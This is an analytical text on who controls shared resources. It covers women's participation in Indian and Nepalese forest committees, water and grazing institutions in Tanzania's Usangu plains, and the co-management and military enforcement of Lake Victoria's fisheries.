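In Gujarat, committees with at most two women held 41 percent of their meetings without any woman present, compared with 13 percent for committees with more than two women. In Nepal, the corresponding shares were 36 percent and 6 percent. Men attended every meeting in both places.

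Part of the difference is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each woman comes to 45 percent of meetings, whatever the others do. A committee with two women will then have no woman present 30 percent of the time, and one with four women only 9 percent of the time, although nobody has become any keener to attend. Agarwal therefore also calculated what share of a committee's women came to an average meeting. If a committee has three women, and 2, 3, 1 and 0 of them attend four successive meetings, the rate is

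(2/3 + 3/3 + 1/3 + 0/3) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

If women encourage each other to come, this rate should rise with their share of the seats. The averages were as follows.

| Women's share of committee seats | Women's attendance rate, Gujarat | Women's attendance rate, Nepal |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 percent | 39 percent | 43 percent |
| 25 to under 33 percent | 74 percent | 56 percent |
| 33 percent or more | 42 percent | 59 percent |

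Agarwal then allowed for other differences between the groups, such as landholdings and migration in Gujarat and firewood shortages in Nepal. The rate was still higher where women held between a quarter and a third of the seats than where they held fewer, by 35 percentage points in Gujarat and 23 in Nepal. On a typical committee, that share is three or four women. She interprets the difference as a critical mass effect, in which a minority begins to take part effectively once it passes a certain share. Women's organisations in many countries use the same reasoning to campaign for a third of the seats.

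The evidence for a threshold at exactly this point is weak. The comparison included only 32 groups in Gujarat and 34 in Nepal, and the difference in Nepal narrowly missed statistical significance. In Gujarat the rate dropped again once women held a third of the seats or more. Agarwal suggests that some women may have assumed others would go, or that there may have been too few such committees to show the effect.

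Women needed a larger share of committee seats to speak at meetings than to attend them. In 36 percent of the Gujarat committees for which Agarwal had answers, the women said that none of them had spoken at the last three meetings they attended. No committee reported the same of its men. Where women held at least a third of the seats, the probability that some of them spoke was 48 percentage points higher in Gujarat, and 27 points higher in Nepal, than where they held less than a quarter. Where they held between a quarter and a third, the gain could not be distinguished from zero. A quota of a quarter might therefore bring women to meetings without leading them to speak.

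Women influenced decisions even less often. They said that speaking up had changed a decision in 17 percent of the Gujarat committees and in about a third of those in Nepal. Only three of the 57 Gujarat committees had a woman in office, and in all three cases a local NGO had provided leadership training. In Nepal, 42 percent of committees had a woman in office, but usually as a deputy, such as a vice-president or joint secretary.

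Women's influence also depended heavily on the committee president. At one of the 17 committee meetings that Agarwal and her staff observed in Gujarat, the members could not agree where to put a water trough for the cattle of two hamlets. A woman suggested a spot midway between the hamlets and near a well. Some men rejected the idea because it came from her, but it was approved after the male president pointed out that it was the most reasonable solution. Elsewhere, a domineering president silenced women who held a third of the seats, and sometimes the men as well.

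In Gujarat, committees with more landless women had better attendance, and women were more likely to speak at their meetings. Landless women needed firewood most, and village notions of respectability restricted them less. Attendance was worse in villages where land was more unequally distributed. A rise of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient for village land, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has it all), went with a rise of about 15 percentage points in the share of meetings that no woman attended.

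In a later study of the same groups, *The power of numbers in gender dynamics*, Agarwal (2014) found that in most of the Gujarat sample, committees with more than two women made stricter rules on firewood and fodder than other committees did. In Nepal, all-women committees also made stricter rules. Agarwal had expected women to relax them. The all-women groups had little choice, because they had received forests that were half the average size and twice as degraded as those of groups with men. But almost all committee members in Nepal also came from landowning families, so strict rules caused them less hardship than they caused landless women.

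The exception was Panchmahals, a district of Gujarat where many of the women on committees were landless. They argued successfully for more collection days each year, though they did not want to open the forest to everybody. Women's seats can therefore do little for the poorest women if women from landowning families fill them, and a count of the women on committees would not show this.

Strict rules did not necessarily leave women worse off. Forests improved more under committees with more women, and villages in Gujarat with a larger share of women on the committee were less likely to report firewood shortages. One reason is that women on these committees were better at keeping out intruders from neighbouring villages. Some of the extra firewood may have come at the expense of women in those neighbouring villages, who are not counted in the village's figures. In Nepal, the all-women groups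 still reported shortages because their forests were small and degraded and could yield little wood, however much the women participated.

These seats were not assigned at random. Some committees had more women because the village already had active women's groups, or because a sympathetic leader or NGO worker had encouraged women to join. Either could have raised attendance even if the number of seats had stayed the same. Trials of reserved seats are a better test of cause and effect.

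The gap between women's presence and their influence has persisted. In a 2025 survey on community forestry, women did much of the planting and collection of forest products but had little part in preparing management plans, raising funds or monitoring. The estimated probability of participating was under 5 percent for women without education and over 90 percent for those with at least secondary schooling. Women from households with someone on the executive committee were nearly twice as likely to take part as others. Agarwal found that illiteracy made almost no difference to whether women spoke up, but she studied women who already had seats, so education may matter most for getting a seat.

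Holding office may not give a member influence. In *Justice and Equity in Community Forestry*, a woman who is secretary of a user group in Nepal's Kavrepalanchok district says that she sits on the committee "just as a mud statue". She signs decisions and cheques when told to, without knowing what others do with them. Her post would put her on the highest of the six levels of participation, yet by her own account she has less influence than an ordinary member who argues at meetings. Her signature may even do harm, because it approves payments that nobody has explained to her.

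### When capture recedes

Elite capture can change over time within a village. Saito-Jensen and colleagues found that the local elite's control of the forest programme in Mohammed Nagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, rose and then fell. Researchers who survey each village only once therefore cannot distinguish lasting capture from a temporary phase. The sequence alone does not show why capture declined, but other villages provide evidence on how weaker members gain power.

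People shut out of a forest can gain some influence by making its rules hard to enforce. In a Gujarat village where the committee had banned firewood collection, women quarrelled with the forest guard so persistently that he threatened to resign. The committee discussed the problem only after that, and agreed to open the forest for a few days a year. Protecting a forest requires some cooperation from the people it excludes, so they have leverage roughly like that of the downstream farmer who refuses to dig. But those who break the rules risk punishment. A woman in the hills of Uttar Pradesh had to pay 20 Indian rupees to get her axe back after a guard caught her cutting a fallen log. In one hill village, women, many of them from poor and low-caste households, made up 70 to 80 percent of reported offenders between 1951 and 1991, so four decades of rule-breaking had apparently not won them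 acceptable rules.

Many women watch the forest informally and notice illegal cutting that male patrols miss, so they also have labour to withhold. All-male patrols have trouble with women intruders, who sometimes threaten to accuse them of harassment. But when women caught someone, they had to hand the case to a committee of men, who sometimes imposed no punishment. Agarwal found several places where the women then gave up, which deprived the committees of some of their best guards. In an earlier study of twelve forest councils in the Uttar Pradesh hills, the four that the researchers considered robust all had active women's associations. This suggests that women's involvement strengthens councils, though strong councils may also make it easier for such associations to flourish.

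Outside pressure also seems to have mattered. In Gujarat, donors and independent observers criticised the absence of women in the mid-1990s, and local NGOs began to train their staff and take villagers to see other groups. Among groups formed after 1995, the share of meetings without any woman was about 20 percentage points lower, although the estimate is imprecise. A firmer result in Agarwal's data counts against relying purely on local initiative. The share of meetings without any woman was about 32 points higher in groups that villagers had started themselves than in groups that the forest department or an NGO had helped to set up. Villagers who organise without outside help are likely to follow custom, which kept women out of public decisions.

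In the southern Indian state of Karnataka, an NGO encouraged members of women's savings groups to join the forest groups, and some members went door to door to persuade others. In several villages, 80 to 90 percent of the savings group members joined the forest group's general body, and they were quite vocal in meetings with men. They already knew each other and had experience of running a group together, which a woman the men pick to fill a quota may lack.

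Elites sometimes choose to change how they treat the poor. *What makes local elites work for the poor?* (2007) describes the Sundari user group, in the central part of the same lowlands as the group with the discounted timber. Its leaders used the forest's resources to subsidise goat farming and other sources of income for poor members and to build houses for the homeless. These subsidies were visible and had a stated purpose, whereas the timber discount went to whoever could pay in advance. The case study attributes the leaders' actions to occasions they had to reflect critically on how they treated the poor, and to their work with outside facilitators who understood local power relations well. Local elites still ran the group, as they did in the Indonesian villages where elite control had not led to capture. Poor members gained a good deal, but their gains depended on the leaders remaining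 willing to help them.

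## Water and grazing in Tanzania's Usangu plains

Critical institutionalists look to everyday social life to explain why poor people put up with rules written by better-off neighbours, as many villagers did with forest rules in Nepal and India. Much of their evidence comes from the Usangu plains in south-western Tanzania, where the development researcher Frances Cleaver has worked for about twenty years. Her research suggests that a dominant group can capture a shared resource without plotting to, because people follow custom and want to stay on good terms with each other.

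*How institutions elude design* (Cleaver and Franks, 2005) describes a river basin of about 22,000 square kilometres with around 500,000 inhabitants. The upper part is steep, wooded and rainy. Farmers grow rice and other crops on a wide plain below it, and herders graze cattle lower down on grassland that floods for part of the year. The remaining water flows out through the Great Ruaha River towards a national park and Tanzania's main hydroelectric system.

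Smallholders irrigated about 1,000 hectares of the plains in 1960. According to the chapter *Water Competition, Variability*, the irrigated area later grew to between 20,000 and 40,000 hectares. Herders from the north also moved in, mostly between 1960 and 1980. The river began to dry up during the dry season in the mid-1990s. Many people blamed the herders, but research from the 1990s found that the main cause was water taken for irrigation, as Patel, Vedeld and Tarimo (2014) report in *Irrigation Management, Institutions and Local Livelihood Adaptation on Usangu Plains, Tanzania*.

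Franks led a British-funded project that tried to help Tanzanians manage the wetland, and Cleaver worked on it. They knew the villages well as a result, but they were also judging arrangements their own project had helped set up.

The groups labelled "irrigators" and "pastoralists" overlap in Usangu. Successful farmers commonly buy cattle, and rich herders often cultivate large fields because they have plenty of draught animals and family labour. Wealth alone therefore does not make someone part of the elite, since a herder can own more than the farmers who outvote him and still count as an outsider.

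### Who governs the water and the grass

Cleaver and Franks list about twenty kinds of body with an interest in irrigation or herding. These are some of the main ones.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| Village council | Allocates land within the village |
| Water user groups | Manage irrigation water and protect crops from livestock |
| Herders' groups | Press for access to land and water |
| Meetings of elders | Manage resources and settle disputes |
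| Rainmakers, priests and guardians of shrines | Carry on the authority of the old Merere chieftainship |
| Rufiji Basin Water Office | Licenses the taking of water and collects fees |
| Usangu Game Reserve | Keeps herders out of the reserve |
| Magistrate's court | Rules on disputes that reach it |

The system is polycentric because no body on the list has authority over the others. If one body turns people away, they can sometimes try another, but this can be expensive. In one case, two villages drew household water from the same stream, and then the upstream village began using it for irrigation too. The downstream village complained to its district water engineer, but the upstream village was in another region, so the formal settlement had to go through two regional offices about 200 kilometres apart.

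Farmers can use this system more easily than herders can. Farmers' water groups can join into larger bodies, up to the level of the whole basin, and all of these deal mainly with water for crops. Herders' associations do not fit into any such hierarchy. Herders also spend part of the year on distant pastures, away from the home villages where they pay taxes and have a right to attend meetings. Officials near the pastures wanted them to register there too, but the herders were reluctant because they feared being taxed twice.

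Herders rely on vigilante groups called Sungusungu for security. Sukuma and Nyamwezi villagers further north formed the first groups in the early 1980s, mainly to stop cattle theft, and the government later recognised them. In *Institutions, Security, and Pastoralism* (2013), Cleaver, Franks, Maganga and Hall trace how Sungusungu developed in Usangu. They treat it as a hybrid that citizens and the state produced together, and argue that such hybrids benefit some people and disadvantage others.

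### How a new committee inherits old ranks

Such hybrids come about through bricolage, which is French for making things out of whatever is at hand. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used the term to describe ways of thinking, and Mary Douglas later applied it to institutions.

Bricolage usually starts with a practical need, such as a ministry wanting a water committee or a village having to look after a new pump. Villagers usually build the arrangement from existing roles and groups. An elder may become chairman because people already bring him their quarrels. In one of Cleaver's cases, a women's savings group also collected the water charges.

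The new arrangement then needs to seem right to the people who are supposed to obey it, which is more likely if it resembles something they know. Old ranks of wealth, gender, age and ethnicity enter a new committee in this way. If villagers respect a chairman partly because men of his family have always led, the committee gains his authority but also carries over his family's rank. After some years of daily use, few people notice that they could have arranged things differently.

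People innovate through bricolage, but within limits. Cleaver and de Koning illustrate this with an image from de Koning's earlier work, in which someone can turn an umbrella stand into a lampshade but not a space shuttle. Bricolage can also loosen a hierarchy. *Understanding process, power, and meaning in adaptive governance* (Cleaver and Whaley, 2018) discusses three villages in northern Sweden that adapted an ancient village institution, the *byalag*, to help run a nature reserve. Only landowners had belonged to the old *byalag*, but the villagers opened the new one to everyone who lived in the area or had a connection with it. They also told stories about a shared past that played down earlier divisions.

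The handpump at Ukwaheri, a village in Usangu, shows how a sensible rule can lead to inequality. The villagers' committee kept the pump locked except at certain hours, so that everyone came for water at about the same time. Committee members could then watch how much each household took while they or their families collected their own, and they charged households accordingly. This took almost no extra effort, but members sometimes charged a household for what they assumed it used, without checking. Cleaver and Franks write that such low-effort monitoring often reproduced unequal access, although its purpose was only to save effort.

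Rules of debate can have a similar effect. Women, young people and children do much of the work in Usangu's rice fields, but the irrigation committees have almost no women. Women who attend public meetings often say they go just to listen and don't "have the words" to explain their concerns. Earlier research in Tanzania found that men preferred to speak for themselves, while women preferred to choose a few representatives to present their joint view. A meeting where each person is expected to stand up and argue therefore favours men, even if its rules treat everyone alike. Some of the poorest people cannot follow the discussion because they never went to school and do not speak Swahili, the common language.

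A rule about irrigated land shuts out poor farmers. Many of them have fields at the tail of the canal, where water may not come when they have the labour to use it, so they rent the land out for a small sum rather than leave it dry. By doing so they lose the right to take part in decisions about sharing the water, and the people with most reason to complain about supply at the tail are then missing from the meetings. The same families also find it hard to supply labour for cleaning the channels, which further weakens their claim. Village authorities can take back a neglected field and give it to somebody else.

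Together, the parts of this rule leave control of the water with farmers who already get enough of it, though each part is easy to defend. It seems reasonable that the people who use the water should decide about it, and Ostrom's own principles tie benefits to costs. The poor comply because renting out the land is the best choice they have that season.

### A grazing area far from the village

After complaints that herders' cattle were grazing on farmers' crops, one village council in Usangu marked out a grazing area far from the village. The herders, who were nominally members of the village assembly, thought the land was unsuitable for cattle, but the council took no account of their view.

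The farmers gained protection for their crops and gave up very little. The herders had to take their animals further to reach grazing they considered bad. Cleaver and Franks do not record how strictly the herders kept to the new area, but their other findings suggest why herders would hesitate to challenge such a decision.

Farmers outnumber herders and dominate local politics, so the herders would probably have lost a vote. Many farmers also see herders, even those who have settled, as backward people who are just passing through and so lack a full right to make decisions about village land. Sukuma herders, who migrated to Usangu, had often gained access to land and water by deferring to the customs and authorities of the indigenous Sangu. Openly defying the council might have put that access at risk.

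People in Usangu also strongly prefer to avoid open conflict. Elders tend to overlook small offences and work towards compliance over time. When they impose a fine, they often set it according to what the offender can pay, and may accept a stool or cooking pots instead of money. The proceeds frequently pay for beer or a feast to celebrate forgiveness. It can therefore be wiser to grumble and occasionally let cattle stray than to demand a ruling. Neighbours who depend on each other for trade, labour and marriage have good reason to value this leniency, but people at the margins of village life get less of it.

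The herders also had little to bargain with. Downstream farmers on a canal can refuse to help dig it, but the farmers here wanted nothing from the herders except that they keep their cattle away.

Whether this was elite capture is debatable. Cattle do destroy crops, and a majority that outvotes a minority is not always an elite. But the farmers had more influence and standing, and the council's decision put nearly the whole burden of a shared problem on the herders. The council could have kept cattle out of the fields and still asked the herders which land would suit them.

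Herders fared worse in their dealings with the national government, which evicted them from the plains in a planned operation in 2007. Patel and colleagues cite the researcher Martin Walsh, who argued that the herders were scapegoats for the drying of the river.

A later project, run by the conservation organisation WWF with British aid money from 2011 to 2016, held workshops where farmers, companies, officials and conservationists could discuss the basin's water. The organisers set out to include marginalised people, and an evaluation found that some marginalised groups had gained a stronger voice, but the organisers never secured significant representation for herders. Cleaver and Whaley suspect that the common view of herders as destroyers of the environment had influenced the project without anyone intending it. National policy also favoured irrigated farming as a source of food, while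 conservationists had money and powerful supporters. Cleaver and Whaley's explanation is plausible, but they reinterpreted an evaluation and conversations with the project's adviser, and did no new fieldwork to test it. Herders who move with the seasons may also be hard to bring to a series of workshops.

Farmers could break rules more comfortably. The law forbade farming on riverbanks and in riverbeds, and workshop participants agreed to protect water sources, but people kept planting there. They could say they were poor and had to eat, or that their fathers had farmed the same land. Some of the officials who condemned the practice at meetings may well have had riverside plots themselves.

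### Objections to the approach

Cleaver and de Koning compare three accounts of Usangu by researchers who disagree about how its many institutions affect the weak. Els Lecoutere studied irrigation and found less conflict than she had expected. She thought that having a choice of institutions could help some people settle disputes creatively. Odgaard found in a long-term study that customary and state arrangements together doubly disadvantaged herders, poor women and fishers. Cleaver and her colleagues found that herders could choose the institutions that suited them and adapt others, but could not overcome state policies and economic trends that restricted herding. The accounts are partly compatible because they concern different people and disputes, but they still make it hard to predict what would happen in another river basin.

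The method makes generalising difficult because a researcher may need years in a few villages to learn who defers to whom, and cannot repeat this in hundreds of places. Komakech tried to map the institutions of an entire river basin but found the task unworkable, so he followed the water and studied whatever institutions he met on the way.

*Formalization of water allocation systems and impacts on local practices*, a study of highland and lowland farmers in Tanzania's Hingilili catchment, found that new institutions need roots in local practice but that this is not enough to make them succeed. Researchers also have to consider features of the place itself, such as who is upstream.

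Officials also complain that they cannot do much with the results. Ostrom's principles fit on one page, and aid agencies soon turned them into checklists, although she denied that they were a blueprint. Cleaver and Franks instead ask for detailed knowledge of social relations, which takes much longer to gather than most projects last. Hall and colleagues describe the problem as "making complexity legible".

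Some of the advice is more usable. *Reinventing institutions* (Cleaver, 2002) argues that planners should judge an institution by its content and effects as well as its form. In practice, they would check whether farmers at the tail end of a canal received water before judging a village's committee a success. *Water Governance and Livelihoods* (Franks, Cleaver and colleagues, 2013) draws on work in Usangu's Kimani catchment. It recommends mapping all the institutions in a place before trying to improve its water supply, and building canals and gates that suit those institutions. A planner who follows this advice still has to choose between working through powerful local people, who can get things done, and working against their control.

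Critics can also object that critical institutionalists find power everywhere. If a woman speaks at a meeting and loses, they can point to male dominance. If she stays silent, they can say she has learned not to speak, and if she says she is content, that custom has shaped what she wants. Any of these may be true, but a theory that can explain every outcome in the same way cannot be refuted. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating beforehand what they would expect to see without domination. For instance, quiet people might still get their share of the water, or speak freely when interviewed alone. The rule about rented land withstands this objection well because it takes a specific right away from specific people.

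There is also evidence from Usangu for Ostrom's principles. Patel and colleagues compared traditional, improved and formally organised irrigation schemes. Households in the schemes closest to the principles reported better access to water and more secure incomes, while farmers in traditional schemes were poorer. Many farmers liked the new formal institutions but still relied on traditional ones. The more formal schemes had also received more investment, which could explain part of the difference. The comparison covers people who farm in irrigation schemes, so it doesn't test whether a well-run scheme treats herders fairly.

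In *Reflections on evolving water management institutions and institutional bricolage*, Mosha, Vedeld and colleagues (2016) studied irrigation schemes in two other Tanzanian districts and found that some informal adaptations weakened social norms and threatened sound water management.

### Adding power to Ostrom's framework

Several researchers have tried to combine the two traditions. They start from Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework, a general guide to studying how people govern something together. A researcher first describes the physical conditions, the community and the rules, then examines the situation in which people make their choices, often as a game with players, options and payoffs. Finally, the researcher looks at the outcomes and how they change the conditions for the next round.

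Applied to the grazing dispute, this would cover the crops, the cattle, the two groups and the council's voting rules. It could easily leave out why the council thought so little of the herders' opinion. Floriane Clement's "politicised" version of 2010 adds two conditions. The first, political economy, covers the wider interests and history behind a local situation, such as a national policy that favours irrigated farming. The second, discourse, covers the accepted ways of talking about a problem, such as the belief that herders dried up the river.

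Whaley (2018), in *The Critical Institutional Analysis and Development (CIAD) Framework*, keeps Clement's additions and drops the game theory. He also stops treating the conditions as separate, because they shape each other. Gender, for example, involves bodies, beliefs and rules at once. His largest change is to treat rules and resources as things people reproduce by using them, usually without meaning to. When Sukuma herders defer to Sangu authorities, they gain access to pasture but also help maintain the order that ranks them as outsiders.

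Whaley's framework describes bricolage better than the original does, but it does not provide definite predictions like the game-theoretic benchmark of selfish play used in the irrigation experiment. Whaley offers it as a guide to questions and methods, and thinks it may be especially useful to less experienced researchers.

The political scientist Prakash Kashwan looks for power mainly in national politics. His book *Democracy in the Woods* (2017) compares struggles over forest land in India, Tanzania and Mexico. He argues that peasants did best in Mexico, where the dominant party had been under pressure to create organisations that carried peasants' demands into policy. In Tanzania, and for the most part in India, such channels were weak and governments protected forests by excluding people. The comparison explains why weak groups in similar villages may have very different allies, which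 a study of one village could miss.

Maasai herders elsewhere in Tanzania have gained more from the state than the herders of Usangu did. With help from donors and other outside organisations, they have used national laws to set up common areas, including forests, where cattle may graze and farms may not expand. They rely on these pastures in the wet season, when their animals would otherwise damage crops. The Maasai took part in village government as citizens, and the common areas also served the state's aims of conserving nature and reducing conflict between farmers and herders. In Usangu, the government and conservationists saw herding as a threat to those aims.

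## Lake Victoria's fisheries and the return of central enforcement

The herders of Usangu could appeal to many authorities, but none stopped the national government from evicting them. On Lake Victoria, a national government removed the local authorities themselves. Tanzania holds 51 percent of the lake's roughly 68,000 square kilometres, Uganda 43 percent and Kenya 6 percent. About 200,000 boat owners and crew fish there. The most valuable catch is Nile perch, a large fish that colonial officials introduced in the 1950s and that factories now process for export. When Benkenstein (2011) studied the fishery, fish earned Uganda more foreign currency than anything except coffee. People in the region eat most of the Nile tilapia and the small silver fish called dagaa, or mukene in Uganda.

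### Four layers of authority

From the late 1990s the three governments introduced co-management, in which a government and the users of a resource share power and responsibility. Nunan (2020), in *The political economy of fisheries co-management*, explains that the fisheries departments had lost much of their capacity, and that officials expected fishers to obey rules more readily if they helped manage the lake. The World Bank paid for the first local units, and from 2004 the European Union paid for a common design across the three countries.

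| Layer | Who took part | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Beach management unit (BMU) | Everyone working in fishing at a landing site, through an elected committee | Register fishers, receive newcomers, join patrols, charge some fees, propose plans and budgets |
| District, or county in Kenya | Elected councillors and local fisheries officers | Carry out policy locally, collect landing fees |
| National ministry and fisheries department | Ministers and civil servants | Make policy and set the rules on nets, hooks and boats |
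| Lake Victoria Fisheries Organisation | The three governments | Harmonise policies and the methods for assessing fish stocks |

About 1,000 BMUs covered almost 1,500 landing sites, according to The Conversation's *How corruption encourages illegal fishing on Lake Victoria*. Each BMU had a committee of 9 to 15 people. The rules reserved 30 percent of the seats for boat owners, 30 percent for boat crew, 30 percent for a mixed group that included fish processors, boat builders and net repairers, and 10 percent for fish traders. At least three members had to be women. The governments chose these quotas because male boat owners had dominated earlier committees.

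On a committee of ten, the three owners would need allies to win a vote. They might easily find them among the crew, since a crew member who opposes his boat's owner could lose his job. The rule on women was also weaker on large committees, where three seats could be a fifth of the total. In the Indian and Nepalese forest groups that Agarwal studied, women spoke noticeably more only where they held at least a third of the seats.

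The quotas also divided seats on a body with limited powers. Mpomwenda, Tómasson and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Co-Operation to Coercion in Fisheries Management* that governments expected fishers to follow the fishing rules rather than help write them. This falls short of Ostrom's third principle. Uganda's main fisheries law, which dated from 1970, did not mention co-management. The lake formally had many centres of authority, but the local ones had little protection if a government turned against them.

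### Bribes, fees and favours

In 2015 Nunan's team interviewed 133 people at 18 landing sites, six in each country. The interviewers asked about illegal fishing. They did not ask about corruption, but about half of the boat owners and crew raised it, as did 30 percent of the traders and processors. Interviewees accused BMU leaders, village councillors, fisheries staff, police and judges. Some fishers reportedly paid regularly to use illegal nets, while others paid when caught. According to The Conversation, government officers also warned some fishers about patrols in advance.

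People who raise corruption unprompted are probably not just agreeing with an interviewer. Their answers suggest that many people who held posts, whatever their occupation, were taking money to shield others from the rules. The answers do not show that boat owners as a class controlled the committees, or measure how much anyone took. The team also interviewed whoever was at the landing site that day, so the sample may not be representative.

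Officials and politicians also had reasons to keep the BMUs weak. Village councils sometimes stopped BMUs from enforcing rules, and in some places local governments competed with them for fees. Politicians told fisheries staff to halt enforcement before elections and secured the release of arrested fishers. One fisheries officer said that some colleagues resented losing power and "worked tirelessly to ensure co-management fails". Local governments also auctioned the right to collect landing fees, and the winner often collected far more than the minimum it had to hand over. In Uganda, BMUs were entitled to a quarter of the revenue from permits for moving fish but did not always receive it.

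*Power Struggle, Dispute and Alliance Over Local Resources* (Béné, Belal and colleagues, 2009) reviewed similar programmes in inland fisheries across sub-Saharan Africa. In most cases, co-management changed how power and responsibility were divided without improving governance. Nunan cites its findings that traditional chiefs captured the new arrangements in several countries and that governments kept most of the power. Lake Victoria more closely resembles the second pattern. A review of existing programmes can show that these problems are common, but not what would have happened without co-management.

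In Tanzania, the BMUs helped reduce fishing with poison and dynamite. Obiero, Abila and colleagues (2015), in *The challenges of management*, found that Kenyan BMUs performed social tasks well but enforced fishing rules poorly.

### Uganda sends in soldiers

Uganda's central government began bypassing the BMUs years before it suspended them. Fred Mukisa, the state minister for fisheries from 2006 to 2011, created an armed enforcement unit outside the fisheries department. The unit had too little fuel and equipment. Fishers told Nunan's team that its officers demanded bribes even from people who fished legally, and sold confiscated nets without telling the BMUs.

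Uganda's part of the lake had 409 BMUs in 2014. In November 2015, during an election campaign, President Yoweri Museveni suspended the BMUs and the government's own fisheries officers, citing corruption. The ministry's formal notice in December set a three-month suspension and replaced the BMUs with landing site committees, which district governments would establish. In May 2016 the ministry extended the suspension to the end of July, but the committees were still in place when Nunan published her study in 2020.

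The army began its large operation on the lake in February 2017, fifteen months after the suspension, although some accounts treat the two as a single event. A new Fisheries Protection Unit divided the Ugandan waters into eight sectors, each under a senior officer with 8 to 17 soldiers.

The government also rewrote the BMU guidelines in 2016. Under the new guidelines, boat owners would hold five of nine committee seats, enough to outvote everyone else. Crew would have two seats, and traders and the mixed group would have one each. The government had not put these guidelines into effect by 2020, but they show that it preferred to put boat owners in charge.

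*Polycentric to monocentric governance* (Mudliar, 2020) describes a shift on Lake Victoria from many centres of authority towards one. Mudliar distinguishes power by design, which sets up the formal structure, from pragmatic power, which lies in how officials apply or ignore that structure, and framing power, which lies in how they describe a problem. The formal structure on the lake left room for sharing power, but higher officials then took over or dismantled the lower bodies on the grounds that they lacked capacity. That justification is partly circular where the same governments had kept money from those bodies. Mudliar also concludes that the failure of links between the levels was deliberate, which is harder to establish because neglect and a plan to weaken local bodies can look alike at the local level.

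Tanzania's government bypassed its beach management units without abolishing them. On 1 January 2018 it launched Operation Sangara, in which its agents seized and burned illegal gear. *When promises become pathologies* (Mudaliar 2021), which draws on 25 interviews in Tanzania, found that the operation took local authorities by surprise. The central government had withheld authority, information and money from them, and then took over the work they were unable to do.

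### Fewer small boats, but not more fish

After the soldiers arrived, the state enforced Uganda's fishing rules more strictly, though the rules themselves barely changed. One rule was especially hard on the poor. Boats had to be at least 28 feet (8.5 metres) long, which outlawed the small paddled boats that people used near the shore. The owner of a longer boat seized for illegal nets could get it back after paying a fine, but a short boat was illegal whatever nets it carried.

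Soldiers seized 27,880 boats between February 2017 and August 2020, according to army records that Mpomwenda and colleagues compiled. About 22,300 of these, or 80 percent, were small paddled boats. Yet between surveys in 2016 and 2020, the number of paddled boats fell by only about 8,800, to 8,500. Many owners must have replaced their boats, presumably because they had no better way to earn a living.

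Some illegal gear did become much rarer. The number of small, illegal hooks fell from about 4 million to 1 million, while the number of legal hooks rose from about 500,000 to 3.3 million. The number of illegal multifilament nets, which are sturdier, fell by almost 90 percent. Cheap monofilament nets were harder to eliminate. Soldiers confiscated about 540,000 of them, but the number in use fell by only about 17,000.

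The fish did not clearly recover. A useful measure is the weight of Nile perch that one panel of net catches in an hour, because it falls when fish become scarcer or more boats compete for them. For motorised boats with gillnets, the figures were:

| Year | Kilograms per net panel per hour |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 4.5 |
| 2015 | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 1.8 |

The catch rate fell by a third in ten years under the BMUs and by another 40 percent in the six years after their suspension. Mpomwenda and colleagues suspect there are now too many motorised boats. The catch rate of paddled boats with gillnets did not decline significantly over the whole period.

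Total catches are harder to judge. Mpomwenda and colleagues found no significant increase under the army, but their data have gaps in 8 of the 17 years, and they give two very different figures for the 2015 catch, 117,600 tonnes and less than 50,000. Exports were 60 percent higher in 2019 than at the end of the BMU period, and the number of factories had risen from five to eleven. Exports then fell to their lowest point in 2021, probably in part because of pandemic restrictions.

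Small-scale fishers had lost most of their Nile perch catch before the army arrived. Paddled boats caught about 48,500 tonnes in 2005, just over half of the total. Their catch fell to 13,000 tonnes (35 percent of the total) by 2015 and about 8,000 tonnes (13 percent) by 2021. Ten years of local committees with seats reserved for crew had not protected them, although any committee would have struggled to stop competition from motorised boats. The army's seizures then threatened their remaining boats.

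Most of the evidence on how soldiers treated fishers consists of complaints. Mpomwenda and colleagues report that military operations followed the regulations, but they interviewed only eight army commanders and no fishers. In 2018, reports of violence and of destroyed boats and nets led the Speaker of Parliament to ask the prime minister how the government was responding. In 2024, fishers at Lake Kyoga accused soldiers of extortion and arbitrary arrests, according to the Ugandan news site Business Focus. Museveni acknowledged complaints but said he had sent the army to save an industry close to collapse. None of this establishes whether soldiers took more from fishers than corrupt officials and BMU leaders had taken before.

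### New committees, same army

Museveni announced in August 2025 that "indigenous fishermen" would manage the lakes with the army's help, according to State House's *Indigenous Fishermen To Take The Lead In Protecting The Lake* (2025). In December, during another election campaign, he dissolved both the landing site committees and the Fisheries Protection Unit. eagle.co.ug's *Museveni disbands Fisheries Protection Unit* (2025) links the decision to fishers' complaints of intimidation, brutality and extortion. The army (UPDF) dates his directive to 23 December, while eagle.co.ug dates it to 26 December. Soldiers stayed on the lake, as the army turned the unit into the 155 Marines Battalion under a new commander.

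Museveni put a lieutenant general in charge of reorganising the fishing communities. *Mpigi* (Ssekidde, 2026) lists the limits that the army announced in June 2026 for landing sites in Mpigi district. Each site could have at most 200 fishermen and 66 boats, and one person could keep up to ten boats there, so seven owners could own all the boats at a site. New committees would consist of vetted investors and representatives of indigenous fishers, and a district security committee would be in charge of the process. Some residents asked for time to organise the landing sites themselves.

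The army also banned the use of artificial light to catch mukene. *'You Can't Catch Silverfish During the Day'* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that leaders in Mpigi objected that people can catch this fish effectively only at night. In Kalangala, an island district that had a parliamentary by-election that June, the fisheries minister reassured fishers while campaigning for the ruling party's candidate. Within days, fishers there were celebrating the end of the mukene ban. *Kalangala fishermen celebrate lifting of ban on mukene fishing* (Ssejjoba, 2026) reports that the party had also arranged for the army to return impounded boats, nets and engines to owners it considered innocent. The government did not announce an official reopening of mukene fishing, with conditions, until 10 November.

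In July the minister ordered soldiers to stop taking confiscated fish and gear to their barracks. In September, fisheries officials in the district of Wakiso threatened to resign over alleged assaults by soldiers, which the army denied. allAfrica's *UPDF Marine Arrests Two Police Officers, Two Others Over Lake Victoria Robberies* (2026) reports that by 1 December the marines had arrested two police officers and two other people on suspicion of robbing fishers on the lake.

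The government now says it wants to hand some of the soldiers' work to landing site committees. allAfrica's *Government Moves to Return Fisheries Management to Fishermen* (2026) describes regulations that were awaiting Cabinet consideration in October. Existing elected councils would take on the work without a new vote. The minister said this was because fishers had been electing friends who led illegal fishing. Owners who had paid licence fees would have priority for boat registration, and nobody could register a new boat for two years. The rules would also cut the permitted length of mukene boats from 29 feet to 24, below the minimum that soldiers had enforced.

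### Did power or corruption end the system?

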